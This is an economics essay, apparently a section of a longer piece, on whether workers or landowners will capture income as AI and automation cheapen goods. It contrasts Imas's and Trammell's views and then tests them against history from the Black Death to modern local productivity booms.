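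Imas argues that cheap goods make people richer, and that richer people spend a larger share of their money on things like restaurant meals, private tutors and therapists. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the gap was wider for dining out, entertainment and education. He expects the shift to continue because people want what others can't have, a desire that is hard to satisfy and that he and colleagues have tested in experiments. Automating these services would remove part of what buyers pay for, so they would stay labor-intensive and become relatively more expensive through the Baumol effect. Imas argues that the labor share, the part of national income paid for work, would remain substantial, but not that it must rise. He grants that land, energy and computing may also take much of income.

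He relies most on evidence from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), which studies how employment moved between farming, manufacturing and services in 39 countries after the Second World War. Employment may have moved to services partly because relative prices changed, as Baumol described (the price effect), and partly because people buy relatively more services as they get richer, even if relative prices stay the same (the income effect). From surveys of American households, Comin and colleagues estimated that a household with 1 percent more to spend buys 0.37 percent more farm products, 0.83 percent more manufactured goods and 1.20 percent more services.

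Imas reports that income effects explain over 75 percent of these shifts, a figure from a 2019 draft by Comin and colleagues. The figure was 73 percent in their 2020 draft, and they write only "the bulk" in the abstract of the published article. Both percentages are shares of the change that their model predicts. In the 2020 draft, the model accounts for 97 percent of the variation in farm jobs relative to manufacturing jobs, but 57 percent of the variation in service jobs relative to manufacturing jobs. The economist Timo Boppart had found that income and price effects were about equally important for services in the United States. Comin and colleagues attribute part of the difference between his result and theirs to his assumption that demand for services responds less to price as an economy grows.

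Spending on services also rises less steeply with total spending as countries get rich. The same draft estimates that in 2000, 1 percent more total spending raised spending on services by 1.29 percent in Tanzania and 1.04 percent in the Netherlands. The category also covers phone contracts and bank accounts as well as nursing. Three-quarters may therefore be a good estimate of how far rising income moves people towards services, but it doesn't show whether they want a person to provide them.

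Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, measured labor more directly, by calculating how much of each product's price goes to workers anywhere in its supply chain. Richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive products, so growth by itself should raise labor's share of income. Yet labor's share was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell. Hubmer also estimated that producers replace workers with machines easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above one) that cheaper machines lower labor's share.

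According to Hubmer's 2018 draft, the price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by about 3 percent a year before 1982 and about 6 percent a year afterwards. Cheaper machines and richer households' taste for labor-intensive things offset each other until the early 1980s, after which cheaper machines had the larger effect. Imas cites the draft for that taste, but it also shows that technology can outweigh it for decades.

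### Trammell's case for a labor share of 99 percent

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, is more doubtful. His essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), came out in March, shortly before Imas's, and begins with the best case he can make for the view he goes on to reject. Suppose everyone's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods per person, L is the amount of human services and e is about 2.718. Each bracket starts at zero and approaches one. Machine-made goods can therefore provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services at most one. People could live well without any human services.

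Another unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^−K, and another unit of human services is worth e^−L. Relative prices have to match these values, because otherwise people would buy more of whichever was the bargain. Machines need no workers in this example, so labor's share is the share of spending that goes to human services. With L fixed at one and the price of a human service set to one:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Price of each | Spending on them | Labor's share |
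|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 99% |

In this formula, the curvature of the satisfaction from machine-made goods equals K. Spending on these goods is highest when K and the curvature equal one, and it falls as K rises further, as in Song's test. Trammell notes that any increasing function with an upper limit and steadily shrinking gains could replace the first term.

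Richer households in this economy also spend a larger share of their budgets on human services, a pattern similar to the one in Hubmer's data. When K is 5, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human services, while a very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on them.

L need not stand for labor. If the formula had a third term, for a fixed amount of land that people valued as much as human services, workers and landowners would each receive a little under half of all spending at K = 10. The argument that human services will absorb the money freed by cheap goods therefore applies equally to land. Trammell makes the same point about goods including natural beaches, minerals, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and anything under patent. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American output, and the arts, entertainment and recreation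 make up 1.1 percent, about half of which is wages. Neither sector looks like an obvious candidate to take up most of the economy.

Trammell asks about labor's share of income, and he thinks wages could rise even as that share fell. A high labor share would not help most workers if it went to a few famous performers.

### Cheap goods for contests

People can keep spending money on some products even though machines can make them in any quantity. A country buys missiles largely because its rivals have them, and a company needs better lawyers than the other side has. Trammell calls these contest goods, and his other examples include marketing, hacking, cybersecurity, religious evangelism and beauty products.

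Suppose two firms compete for customers worth 100 in total, and each wins customers in proportion to the number of advertisements it buys. At 2.50 per advertisement, each firm buys 10 and spends 25, because an eleventh would bring in less than 2.50 worth of customers. If machines cut the price to 0.25, each firm buys 100 and spends 25 again. The two firms still split the customers evenly, but they now run ten times as many advertisements.

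In this example the value of the last advertisement is inversely proportional to the quantity, so the curvature is one. Curvature may differ in other contests. Trammell suggests that once both sides of a lawsuit have spent enough, the strength of the evidence decides the case and further spending is useless, so legal costs would shrink as a share of income. Military spending may instead take a growing share if very large forces leave nothing to chance and the bigger army always wins, because an extra unit is then worth as much as ever.

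Contest goods are bought to compete for something positional, such as the larger share of a market. But the money spent on them goes to whoever owns the machines that make them, so it may do little for landowners or workers. Weapons factories and data centers do need sites, minerals and electricity, so arms races and marketing battles could still raise rents by increasing demand for these.

### Getting richer than the neighbours

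People can also compete over wealth itself. Rich people seek status by buying yachts, sports teams, newspapers and space companies, and some want to rank high among the world's richest. Trammell argues that, once machines can build machines without workers, two people racing to own the most machines could in principle push labor's share of income to zero. He adds that a philanthropist who thinks it good to create happy artificial minds would also never have enough, because they would value the billionth about as much as the first.

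There need not be many such people, because they save more than others do. Someone with 1 percent of all wealth whose fortune grows 5 percent a year, while everyone else's grows 2 percent, would own half of all wealth after about 160 years. Few fortunes have grown steadily for so long, because heirs squander them and foundations give them away. In Patel's interview, Imas said that industrialists have tended to build libraries because they wanted people to admire them. He also argued that if people had enough of what machines produce, the return on owning more machines would drop and the rich would spend more of their money. Trammell replies that people with an unlimited appetite for wealth already exist, and that longer lives could remove the main thing that has held them back.

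The effect on land depends largely on what these savers buy. If their goal is to rank high among the richest, they have no special reason to prefer a house on the best street to another thousand robots, unless the house is the better investment.

### Limited time

Watching a play takes an evening, and an evening with friends is then no longer possible. Trammell uses this to argue that demand for human services could fall even if people keep liking them as much as ever. He offers a second formula, in which people divide their time between human services and machine-made goods:

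satisfaction = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^−K) + L

L is now the fraction of time spent on human services, and N is the quality of machine-made goods. Moving an hour from machines to people gains one unit for every N × (1 − e^−K) units lost. Once that product exceeds one, people stop using human services completely. If N is 2, this happens when K reaches about 0.7. Many riders already choose a driverless taxi over one with a driver, and some would do so even if the driver's labor were free.

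The formula is harsh because it treats the tenth hour with another person as being as valuable as the first. If the first hour each day mattered far more, people would keep some human company however good the machines became. But time clearly affects demand for some goods. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) uses two field experiments to study what people do instead when they use Facebook and Instagram less. The time each activity takes had a significant effect on what they switched to.

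This limit affects spending on land less than spending on concerts, because an owner can pay for a beach house all year and stay in it for only two weeks.

### New products

Trammell's strongest objection is that new inventions can raise the ceiling on satisfaction from machine-made goods. Singers receive almost none of the world's spending today, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would then spend nearly everything on singers, since a song takes as much labor as ever. People instead invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today because other companies kept launching new drinks. Oil's share of output rose even though production grew about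 a thousandfold, as people went from burning oil in lamps to using it for cars, jets and plastics.

To include invention, Trammell rewrites the satisfaction from machine-made goods as N × (1 − e^(−K/N)), where the ceiling N rises as new products appear. If N and K are both 10 and L is still one, labor's share is 9 percent. If machine output then rises to 100 units per person and nobody invents anything, labor's share rises to 99 percent. If inventions raise the ceiling to 100 as well, the share falls to 1 percent. The share would stay at 9 percent if the ceiling rose to about 30.

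The same calculation works if L is land. Without new products, the rent on a plot, measured in machine-made goods, rises about 8,000-fold. With the ceiling at 100, the rent doesn't change, while people have ten times as many goods to pay it with. So new products could reduce landowners' share of spending as much as workers'.

Households seem to value variety. According to the University of Chicago working paper *The Rise of Niche Consumption*, the growing range of products has let people choose ones closer to their tastes, which made them better off by about half a percent a year in the categories its data cover. New products need not hurt labor. *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) presents a model in which demand keeps moving towards more sophisticated goods, to explain why labor has kept a substantial share of income through centuries of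 automation. This explanation is easier to believe when new goods need people to design and make them at first, but Trammell expects advanced machines to do the inventing too.

### Where Imas and Trammell disagree

At first Imas said the two essays answered different questions. He was asking what rich economies will spend money on as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, and Trammell was asking what happens to the labor share in the very long run. When Trammell objected in the comments under Imas's essay, Imas agreed that the questions overlap and that he and Trammell disagree about whether new machine-made products will outweigh the shift in spending towards work done by people.

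Trammell and Imas also have different jobs in mind. Trammell writes mostly about performers, who are a tiny part of the economy, while Imas means nurses, teachers, carers, waiters and therapists, in sectors that employ nearly 50 million Americans. He expects machines to take over a doctor's paperwork, but thinks people would still pay for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. The broader category makes a substantial labor share more plausible, but most of those workers currently do things that machines can't do well, so their pay doesn't measure how much patients and parents value having a human do the work.

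Imas suggests looking at today's billionaires, who can afford any automated product and still buy handmade clothes and hire private trainers. Trammell answers that the rich in every century have spent more than the poor on handmade things, yet societies hundreds of times richer than medieval ones do not spend most of their money that way. Imas correctly replies that medieval lords had no automated alternatives. But billionaires' purchases show only what they prefer among products that exist now, so Trammell has the better argument on this point.

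The best evidence for deciding between these models would be how much people pay for a human when a machine does the job equally well. Imas proposes asking people how much they would pay for the same service with every task automated, and then with one task left to a person. Real purchases would be more convincing, especially repeat purchases by people who are used to the automated version. Driverless taxis are an early case, and many riders will pay more to ride without a human driver. If parents with access to an excellent AI tutor kept paying much more for a human one, that would support Imas's view.

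Updating Hubmer's measurements, which end in 2015, and separating new products from old ones would also help. If the products that richer households move to still have more labor in their supply chains as automation spreads, Imas's shift is strong enough to matter. If labor's share keeps falling within every income group's basket, new machine-made goods are outweighing that shift.

The most useful numbers to track for rents are how much households spend in total on automated goods and how much the very rich save. Song proposes comparing cities and industries that automation reaches at different times, to see whether rents rise where total spending on automated goods falls. The comparison would have to account for new building and for people moving in, which also affect rents. Imas said in Patel's interview that economists don't know how strongly demand for most products responds to price.

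## The long record of land, wages and prices

The number of people working a fixed amount of land has changed greatly several times, and historians have collected enough records of past wages, rents and prices to compare the effects with the models' predictions.

### Fewer workers on the same land

In October 1347 ships from the Crimea brought plague to Messina in Sicily. Over the next five years the disease killed between 30 and 50 percent of the people of Europe and the Middle East, but it left fields, barns and livestock intact. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama 2020), a review of the evidence, puts the average death rate at 40 percent across 274 places with records. About 80 percent of people died in Trento and 45 percent in nearby Verona. The plague is unusually useful as a natural experiment because death rates had no clear relation to a city's size,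 density or trade links, so later differences between cities are unlikely to come from how rich or busy they were before.

The formula behind the example of 900 machine workers also runs in reverse. Suppose landowners and workers each received half of output before the plague, and 40 percent of the workers then died:

| | Elasticity 0.6 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | +48% | +29% | +15% |
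| Total land rent | −37% | −23% | −11% |
| Land's share of output | 42% | 50% | 56% |

Output per survivor rises by 26 to 31 percent in every column, so it is of little use for estimating the elasticity. The split between wages and rent is much more informative.

Wages rose and rents fell across much of Western Europe, though not smoothly. In Florence the real wage of unskilled workers rose 87 percent between 1348 and 1350, and that of skilled workers 27 percent. English real wages first fell by about 20 percent, because prices jumped 27 percent in two years and a law of 1349 limited pay, but then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century. *The Malthusian Economy*, a set of lecture notes, plots English land rents against population from 1275 to 1800. Rents rose and fell with population until the industrial revolution was under way.

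The economist Joshua Wilde used the plague and its later outbreaks to estimate an elasticity of 0.6 for England between 1200 and 1750, as Jedwab and colleagues report. For poor countries today, Wilde and David Weil put the elasticity at 2. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) uses another estimate for pre-industrial England, in which a 1 percent increase in population lowered wages by about 0.7 percent. At that rate, losing 40 percent of the population would raise wages by 43 percent, close to the first column of the table.

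Part of the rise in English wages after the plague may have come from greater efficiency rather than from the scarcity of workers. If only the number of workers changes, the gains in wages and the losses in rent and interest should cancel out once each is weighted by its share of income. Clark (2016), in *Microbes and Markets*, concluded from English wages and prices between 1210 and 1800 that the economy had also become more efficient after the plague, which Clark found surprising because the economy had shrunk. This efficiency gain disappeared when the population grew again in the sixteenth century. An estimate based on wages alone may therefore make land look harder to replace than it was.

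Spain did not fit the pattern. It had plenty of land and few people even before the plague, so extra land per worker was worth little, and income per head fell as markets and trade shrank. Ricardo would have expected this where good land is free.

Workers also needed the freedom to leave a bad employer. After the plague, serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's estate, weakened in Western Europe but not in Eastern Europe. Lords who could hold their workers did not have to pay them what their labor had become worth. Where workers did gain, wealth became more evenly distributed. In the few regions with figures, mostly in Italy, the richest tenth's share of wealth fell from 65–70 percent in the early fourteenth century to about 50 percent by 1450. Inheritance caused part of this fall, because so many deaths broke up large estates.

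Historians disagree about how much better off an English laborer became, because most records give pay by the day. The English had 20 to 27 non-Sunday holidays a year before 1348 and about 40 a century later. Some economists think higher pay led workers to take more time off. The historian John Hatcher replies that the average farm laborer could not have found close to 250 days of work a year at the recorded rates. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal Wages?*, avoid the problem by using the pay of workers hired by the year.

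Landowners who sold may have lost less than those who lived on their rents. Returns on English assets secured by land or houses fell after the plague and stayed low into the nineteenth century, according to a series by Clark that Jedwab and colleagues reproduce. If rent fell by 37 percent while the interest rate dropped from 10 to 6 percent, the price of a site would rise by 5 percent. These interest rates are only illustrative. The historian Paul Schmelzing, who compiled thousands of real interest rates since 1200, found that they declined over centuries, with no lasting break at the plague.

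### The population grows back

As the English population recovered, wages fell again. In *Land rental values and the agrarian economy* (2002), Clark used charities' land records to build a series of farm rents for England and Wales from 1500 to 1912. Charity land is useful because charities rented it out at market rates, whereas many other tenants paid low rents fixed by custom. Income shifted rapidly from wage earners to landowners around 1600, and again around 1800. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), Clark used the pay of building workers to show that real wages had no upward trend in the six centuries before 1800.

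Other historians think England's economy grew slowly all along. A team led by Stephen Broadberry estimated that farm output rose fourfold between 1270 and 1870. Clark objects in *Growth or stagnation?* that the low output this implies for 1300 would have left too little harvest work to employ everyone and made the average farm worker's output worth less than a year's pay. Broadberry's side answers that people worked fewer days in some centuries than in others. If Broadberry's team is right, farmers were getting more out of a fixed amount of land centuries before the first factories.

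Adding people to a village affects wages and rents much as adding machine workers does. In Korinek and Stiglitz's formula, only the total number of workers matters, and in England around 1600, more workers per acre did go with lower wages and higher rents. The number of workers also stops growing for a similar reason. Investors add machines until the wage falls to what a machine costs, and Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued that population grows until the wage falls to what a family needs to survive. The cost of a machine, however, could fall well below what a family needs.

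An extra farm laborer in 1600 raised the demand for land both by working it and by spending most of a small wage on food. A machine needs electricity and some floor space but no food or housing, and the money it earns goes to an owner who may spend it on something that takes little land. Farm rents should therefore rise less when a country adds a million machine workers than when it adds a million people.

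Average output per person also rises when the added workers are machines and falls when they are people. In the earlier example with an elasticity of one, 900 machine workers raised the output of a 100-person economy to 631, or 6.3 per person. If the 900 newcomers had been people, the same output would have been shared among 1,000, leaving only 0.63 each. Most of Malthus's villagers would have stayed poor even if they had divided the landlord's income equally. In an economy of machine workers, people could become poor only because of who owned the machines and the land.

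### Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution resembles automation more closely than population growth does, because machines supplied the added labor. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

In Allen's explanation, the new machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Factory owners saved much of their profits and built more factories, and by the middle of the century they had built enough for wages to start rising with output. Land plays only a small part in this account, because real rent per acre rose slowly throughout.

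Crafts disputes both the size of the pause and its effect on labor's share. By Allen's method, output per worker grew 39 percent between 1780 and 1840, not 46, and newer estimates of national output give 38. The choice of prices for converting money wages into real ones matters more. Real wages rose 21 percent over those sixty years when Crafts divided money wages by the cost of the things workers bought, and 44 percent when he divided them by the price of everything the economy produced. The second figure is higher because British factories were selling cotton cloth ever more cheaply. Employers were paying workers about as large a share of output as before, but the things workers bought had become about 19 percent more expensive relative to what the country made.

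That gap would matter if automation made software and clothing nearly free while workers spent most of their pay on housing. Statisticians could then report a stable labor share while workers fell steadily behind.

Crafts set his estimates beside earlier ones, including Clark's (2010) from *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*. All figures are percentages of national income:

| | Labor, 1770 | Labor, 1860 | Land, 1770 | Land, 1860 | Capital, 1770 | Capital, 1860 |
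|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 56.5 | 44.4 | 21.7 | 8.5 | 21.8 | 47.1 |
| Crafts | 61.0 | 60.2 | 21.8 | 8.5 | 17.2 | 31.3 |
| Clark | 58.4 | 65.1 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 21.5 | 27.2 |

The three estimates disagree about labor's share but agree almost exactly about land's, which fell by more than half. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Crafts took his land figures from Allen, who relied on Clark's 2002 series for the rent of an acre. Clark's rents before 1820 are much higher than those in a rival series by Michael Turner, John Beckett and Bethanie Afton. If the rival series is right, land's share started lower and fell less.

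Crafts called the change a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche", from old landed families to factory owners. Charles Feinstein was less optimistic about workers. His main finding, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on his 1998 article, was that a typical working-class family's standard of living was less than 15 percent higher in the 1850s than in the 1780s. Feinstein adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependents and the costs of city life, which wage series usually leave out.

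The argument has revived with AI, as the journalist Sarah O'Connor describes in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* Kushnarev (2026), in *Labour Market Concentration Since the British Industrial Revolution*, linked records of individual British businesses from 1850 onward and found that labor's share moved with the rate at which firms opened, grew and closed. Even a clear fall in labor's share would therefore not prove that machines had caused it.

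National averages don't show what happened to the people whom machines replaced directly. Cheap machine-spun yarn at first raised handloom weavers' weekly pay, from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

Yet Britain escaped the old link between population and wages as its economy came to depend much less on land. From 1770 to 1820 its population grew by 1.13 percent a year, more than twice the rate the pre-industrial economy could have sustained at constant wages. Crafts calculates that the additional people should have lowered real wages by about 25 percent under the old relationship, but wages rose by 12 percent.

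### How farmland lost its hold

Landowners' income grew while their share was falling. Crafts's growth rates imply that British output in 1860 was about four and a half times what it had been in 1770. Land's share fell from 21.8 percent to 8.5 percent over that period, so on those figures landowners' income had grown to roughly 1.8 times its 1770 level. In the earlier table of machine workers, an elasticity of 2 gave a similar result.

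Land's share had already dropped to 12.5 percent by 1840, mainly because industry and trade grew much faster than farming. People spend a smaller part of their income on food as they get richer, and much of what British factories used did not come from British fields. Coal replaced firewood, which would have needed woodland, and cotton grew overseas, so some of the scarcity of land moved abroad. Cheap foreign grain, the best-known explanation for farmland's decline, came too late to account for this part of it, because tariffs known as the Corn Laws kept grain prices high until 1846.

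After 1870, railways and steamships brought wheat from the American prairies and Ukraine to European ports. Kevin O'Rourke (1997), in *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913*, compared grain prices across countries and used models of whole economies to estimate the effects of cheaper grain. It lowered land rents throughout Europe. It raised real wages in Britain, where few people still worked on farms, but lowered them elsewhere, because farm workers lost more from low grain prices than they gained from cheaper bread. Tariffs in some continental countries protected part of the rents. Clark's charity records also show income shifting from landowners back to wage earners after 1870.

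Landowners in land-rich countries overseas gained some of what European landowners lost. O'Rourke, Alan Taylor and Jeffrey Williamson (1996), in *Factor Price Convergence in the Late Nineteenth Century*, found that wages rose relative to land values in Europe and fell relative to them in land-rich countries such as Australia and the United States. They attributed the change partly to trade and partly to migration and investment, which moved workers and capital to places with plentiful land. Inventions also contributed, since European farmers adopted methods that saved land while American farmers adopted methods that saved labor. This fits the theory Korinek and Stiglitz used, in which inventors work on whatever costs most.

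Farmers continued to need less land per bushel in the twentieth century. An average American acre of corn yielded about 25 bushels in the 1930s and yields more than 170 now, thanks to hybrid seed, nitrogen fertilizer and machinery. Prairie farming, steamships and fertilizer factories all increased the supply of wheat, but nobody has found a similar way to increase the supply of shop sites on the busiest corner.

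### House prices since 1870

Land became expensive again, but in a different place. In *No Price Like Home* (2017), Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger collected annual house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. They found that inflation-adjusted prices stayed roughly constant from the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth and then rose strongly, by amounts that varied widely between countries.

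To separate land from buildings, they assumed that a house combines the two in a fixed way, roughly:

house price = √(land price × construction cost)

Builders' records give the construction cost, so the formula can be solved for the land price. If house prices triple and construction costs double, the land price must have risen to 4.5 times its earlier level (3 × 3 / 2). By this method, rising land prices account for about 80 percent of the increase in house prices since the Second World War, and construction costs account for the rest.

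Because the price of land is calculated by subtracting buildings, every error in the record of buildings appears as a change in the price of land. A modern house has better plumbing and insulation than one built in 1900, and if a price series misses some of that improvement, the formula attributes it to land. The square root also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between land and buildings. If builders find land hard to replace, land's share of the cost of a house grows as land gets more expensive, and the formula overstates how much land prices have risen.

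House prices also do not measure rent, since they can double when interest rates fall even if no tenant pays more. Income data are better evidence of who receives a country's income.

Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) examines capital's share of income in the seven largest rich economies since 1948, after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and machines. The share fell until the 1970s and then rose, ending higher than it began. The entire increase came from housing, whose contribution grew from about 3 percent of income to nearly 10. In all other industries combined, the fall and the rise canceled out. Rognlie counted the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes, as national statisticians do, so much of this income never changes hands.

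Rognlie's figures cover houses as well as the land under them, so they do not isolate land rent. Together with Knoll, Schularick and Steger's result, they make it likely that land accounts for a good part of the increase. British farm landlords collected about a fifth of national income in 1770, and owners of all housing, buildings included, now receive about half that share. A full count would add the land under shops and offices, but residential land probably still brings in a smaller share of income than farmland once did. In most of these countries ordinary households own much of the residential land, whereas a few thousand families once owned most English farmland.

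### What railways did to London

Cheap travel gives a city access to more land, much as imported grain does for a country. In *The Making of the Modern Metropolis* (2020), Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Daniel Sturm studied London between 1801 and 1921, using population counts and the property values that local authorities recorded for taxation. Before the railway, most people lived within walking distance of their work. Steam trains ran at about 20 miles an hour, compared with about 6 for a horse-drawn omnibus, and people moved to the suburbs and commuted. The number of residents in the City of London, the old business center, fell from about 130,000 in 1851 to fewer than 20,000 in 1921, while the number of people who worked there grew.

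Heblich and colleagues used a model to estimate how railways affected London's population and property values. From 1921 census data on where people lived and worked, they estimated how strongly travel time discouraged commuting. They then worked backwards through the nineteenth century and checked that the model matched the older records. When they removed all the railways from the model, London's population fell by up to 51.5 percent and the value of its land and buildings by up to 53.3 percent.

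Railways roughly doubled both London's population and the value of its property, so the value per resident hardly changed. This resembles the earlier example of the simple city that filled up with newcomers, where landowners got the whole gain. The study does not measure what owners lost in the places the newcomers left. A national railway network could have raised rents much more in London than in Britain as a whole.

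Transport may also help explain why house prices stayed flat for so long. Knoll, Schularick and Steger suggest that trains, trams and cars kept bringing new land within reach of jobs until the middle of the twentieth century, and that prices rose once travel stopped getting much faster. The timing fits, but after 1945 many governments also restricted building, subsidized mortgages and limited cities' outward growth at roughly the same time.

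### Prices where productivity stands still

Other things besides land also became relatively expensive. William Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested for the Baumol effect in American industries from 1948 to 2001, examining whether those with slower productivity growth raised their prices faster, sold relatively less and paid their workers differently.

When an industry's productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than another's, its prices rose almost one percentage point a year more slowly. Nearly all the benefit therefore went to buyers rather than to the industry's workers and owners. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices, as Baumol predicted, and their real output shrank relative to the rest. As activity shifted towards them, growth in the whole economy slowed.

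When an industry automates, competition should therefore pass most of the savings to customers, at least over decades and where firms compete as American ones did in that period. Landowners can then collect some of the savings if customers spend them on better locations. Nordhaus's study does not test this second step, because it followed prices within industries and did not trace how households spent the savings.

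Productivity is hardest to measure in services, where the Baumol effect should be strongest. Statisticians can count tons of steel, but they have no good measure of output for many services, and some of their estimates assume that output grows only as fast as hours worked. An industry measured this way will show no growth in output per hour even if its workers become more productive. Nordhaus ran the tests separately on industries with reliable figures and still found that prices followed productivity closely.

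### Farmland, city land and the problem of cause

From the English records available in 1600, one might have predicted that landowners would take a larger share of the country's income each time the workforce grew. That forecast would have looked sound for about two centuries, then failed because people found substitutes for English fields. Housing accounted for the whole increase in capital's share of income after 1950, although house prices in rich countries at that time might have suggested that land no longer mattered.

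Farmland is easier to replace with distant land than city land is. A loaf made from Kansas wheat is as good as one made from Kent wheat, so every new field in Kansas weakened the position of landlords in Kent. A flat an hour away is no substitute for a flat next door, because people are paying to be near each other. Railways made distance matter less for a while, but they also helped cities grow so large that their centers became more valuable than ever. On this evidence, machines that raise crop yields or build cheaply are likely to hold down rents for farmland and plain housing plots. The record offers much less reason to expect the same for central sites. The price rises that Knoll, Schularick and Steger documented happened while food, clothes and appliances were getting cheaper.

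The effect of any one cause in this history is harder to measure, except for the plague. Plague death rates varied almost at random between cities, so economists could compare places that were otherwise alike. They found that a city where 10 percent of people died was still 8.7 percent smaller in 1400, and had on average recovered completely by 1500, mainly because migrants moved in. The decline of British farm rent happened once, in one country, alongside industrialization, free trade, an empire and a growing population, so its causes are hard to separate. O'Rourke's estimates of the effects of grain and Heblich and colleagues' estimates for a London without trains both depend on models of what would have happened otherwise.

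Comparing 14 countries does not show what caused changes in house prices, because most of them grew richer, adopted cars and restricted building in the same decades. A long series can also measure different things at different dates. Farm rent in 1770 went mostly to landlords who did not live on the land, whereas a large part of today's housing income is rent that homeowners are counted as paying themselves. Economists can learn more about causes from booms that reached some towns but not their neighbors, because the neighbors show roughly what would have happened without the boom.

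## Local booms: who captured the gains

Between 1980 and 1990, manufacturing productivity rose by 16.4 percent in San Jose, California, and by 2.0 percent in Cincinnati, Ohio. Hornbeck and Moretti (2019) used differences like this in *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth* to study who gains when a city becomes more productive. They used US Census Bureau records of individual factories to calculate total factor productivity, which is the output a plant gets beyond what its workers, machines and materials account for. They then compared its growth in 193 metropolitan areas during the 1980s with changes in pay, jobs, rents and house values there up to 2010.

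### Predicting a boom from outside the city

Comparing cities directly could mislead, because a city that improves its schools may gain both more productive workers and more people who want to live there. Its rents would then rise for reasons that have little to do with factories. Hornbeck and Moretti therefore used only the part of each city's productivity growth that they could predict from events elsewhere. Suppose that in 1980 a city's factories made 60 percent electronics and 40 percent steel, and that over the next ten years, elsewhere in the country, electronics plants became 20 percent more productive and steel plants 5 percent. The city's predicted growth is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 percent, and nothing that happened inside the city in the 1980s affects it.

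They repeated the exercise using national patenting, other rich countries' exports and share prices in place of factory productivity. These predictors mostly picked out different cities. Richmond was near the top on factory productivity, Stamford on patents, Lexington on exports and Greenville on share prices. The results were similar each time, so a quirk of any one predictor is unlikely to explain them. They all depend on the assumption that cities with the luckier industries would otherwise have developed like the rest.

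By 2000, each 1 percent of extra productivity growth in the 1980s had changed a city as follows:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Jobs | +4.16% |
| Annual earnings per worker | +1.45% |
| Rents | +1.47% |
| Home values | +2.46% |
| Renters' purchasing power | +0.62% |
| Homeowners' purchasing power | +1.11% to +1.60% |

Most of the new jobs went to people who moved in, and their arrival pushed up rents. Homeowners who stay for good avoid the higher rents but can't spend the gain in their home's value, while those who sell and move to a city that has not boomed can.

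Home values rose by more than rents, which suggests that buyers expected rents to keep rising. If a house rents for 10,000 a year and sells for 250,000, the interest rate is 4 percentage points above expected rent growth. A 10 percent productivity gain would raise the rent to about 11,470 and the price to about 311,500. At an unchanged interest rate, buyers would pay that price only if they expected rents to grow about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than before.

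### How much renters kept

Hornbeck and Moretti's drafts and published paper give different impressions of how renters fared. According to the 2019 abstract, higher living costs largely offset renters' higher earnings. In the version published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, Hornbeck and Moretti (2024) wrote that local workers benefited even after subtracting the increase in housing costs.

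The two statements are compatible because they subtract different costs. Housing takes about a third of spending, but expensive land also raises the prices of other things, such as haircuts, restaurant meals and the daycare in Doucet's example. Hornbeck and Moretti estimated that a 1 percent rise in rents raises these other prices by 0.35 percent, so it raises a renter's cost of living by 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.35, or 0.56 percent. A 1.47 percent rise in rents therefore raises the cost of living by 0.83 percent, which reduces an earnings gain of 1.45 percent to the 0.62 percent in the table. Subtracting only housing costs would leave 0.96 percent, about two-thirds of the raise.

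Even on the harsher measure, renters came out ahead, keeping about 43 percent of their pay gains. (The draft says they lost "roughly two-thirds", but its own figures give 57 percent.) In Ricardo's model, where the supply of land is fixed, they would have kept none of the gain.

### What decides the split

Hornbeck and Moretti explain how the gains are split with a model of two cities. When productivity rises in one, wages there go up and people move in from the other. Each newcomer lowers the wage a little and raises rents. People stop moving when the next person would not gain enough to leave home. The split depends on how readily builders add homes and how attached people are to where they live.

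The table applies their formulas to a 10 percent productivity gain, using illustrative inputs. In this example, people spend 30 percent of their income on housing, and 1 percent more workers lowers the wage by 0.2 percent. A 1 percent increase in residents raises rents by 1 percent in the city that doesn't boom and in a booming city where building is easy, but by 5 percent in a booming city where building is hard. In the last column, people are also ten times as attached to their home city.

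| | Easy to build | Hard to build | Hard to build, people reluctant to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | +6.7% | +3.7% | +1.4% |
| Wage | +8.7% | +9.3% | +9.7% |
| Rent | +6.7% | +18.5% | +6.9% |
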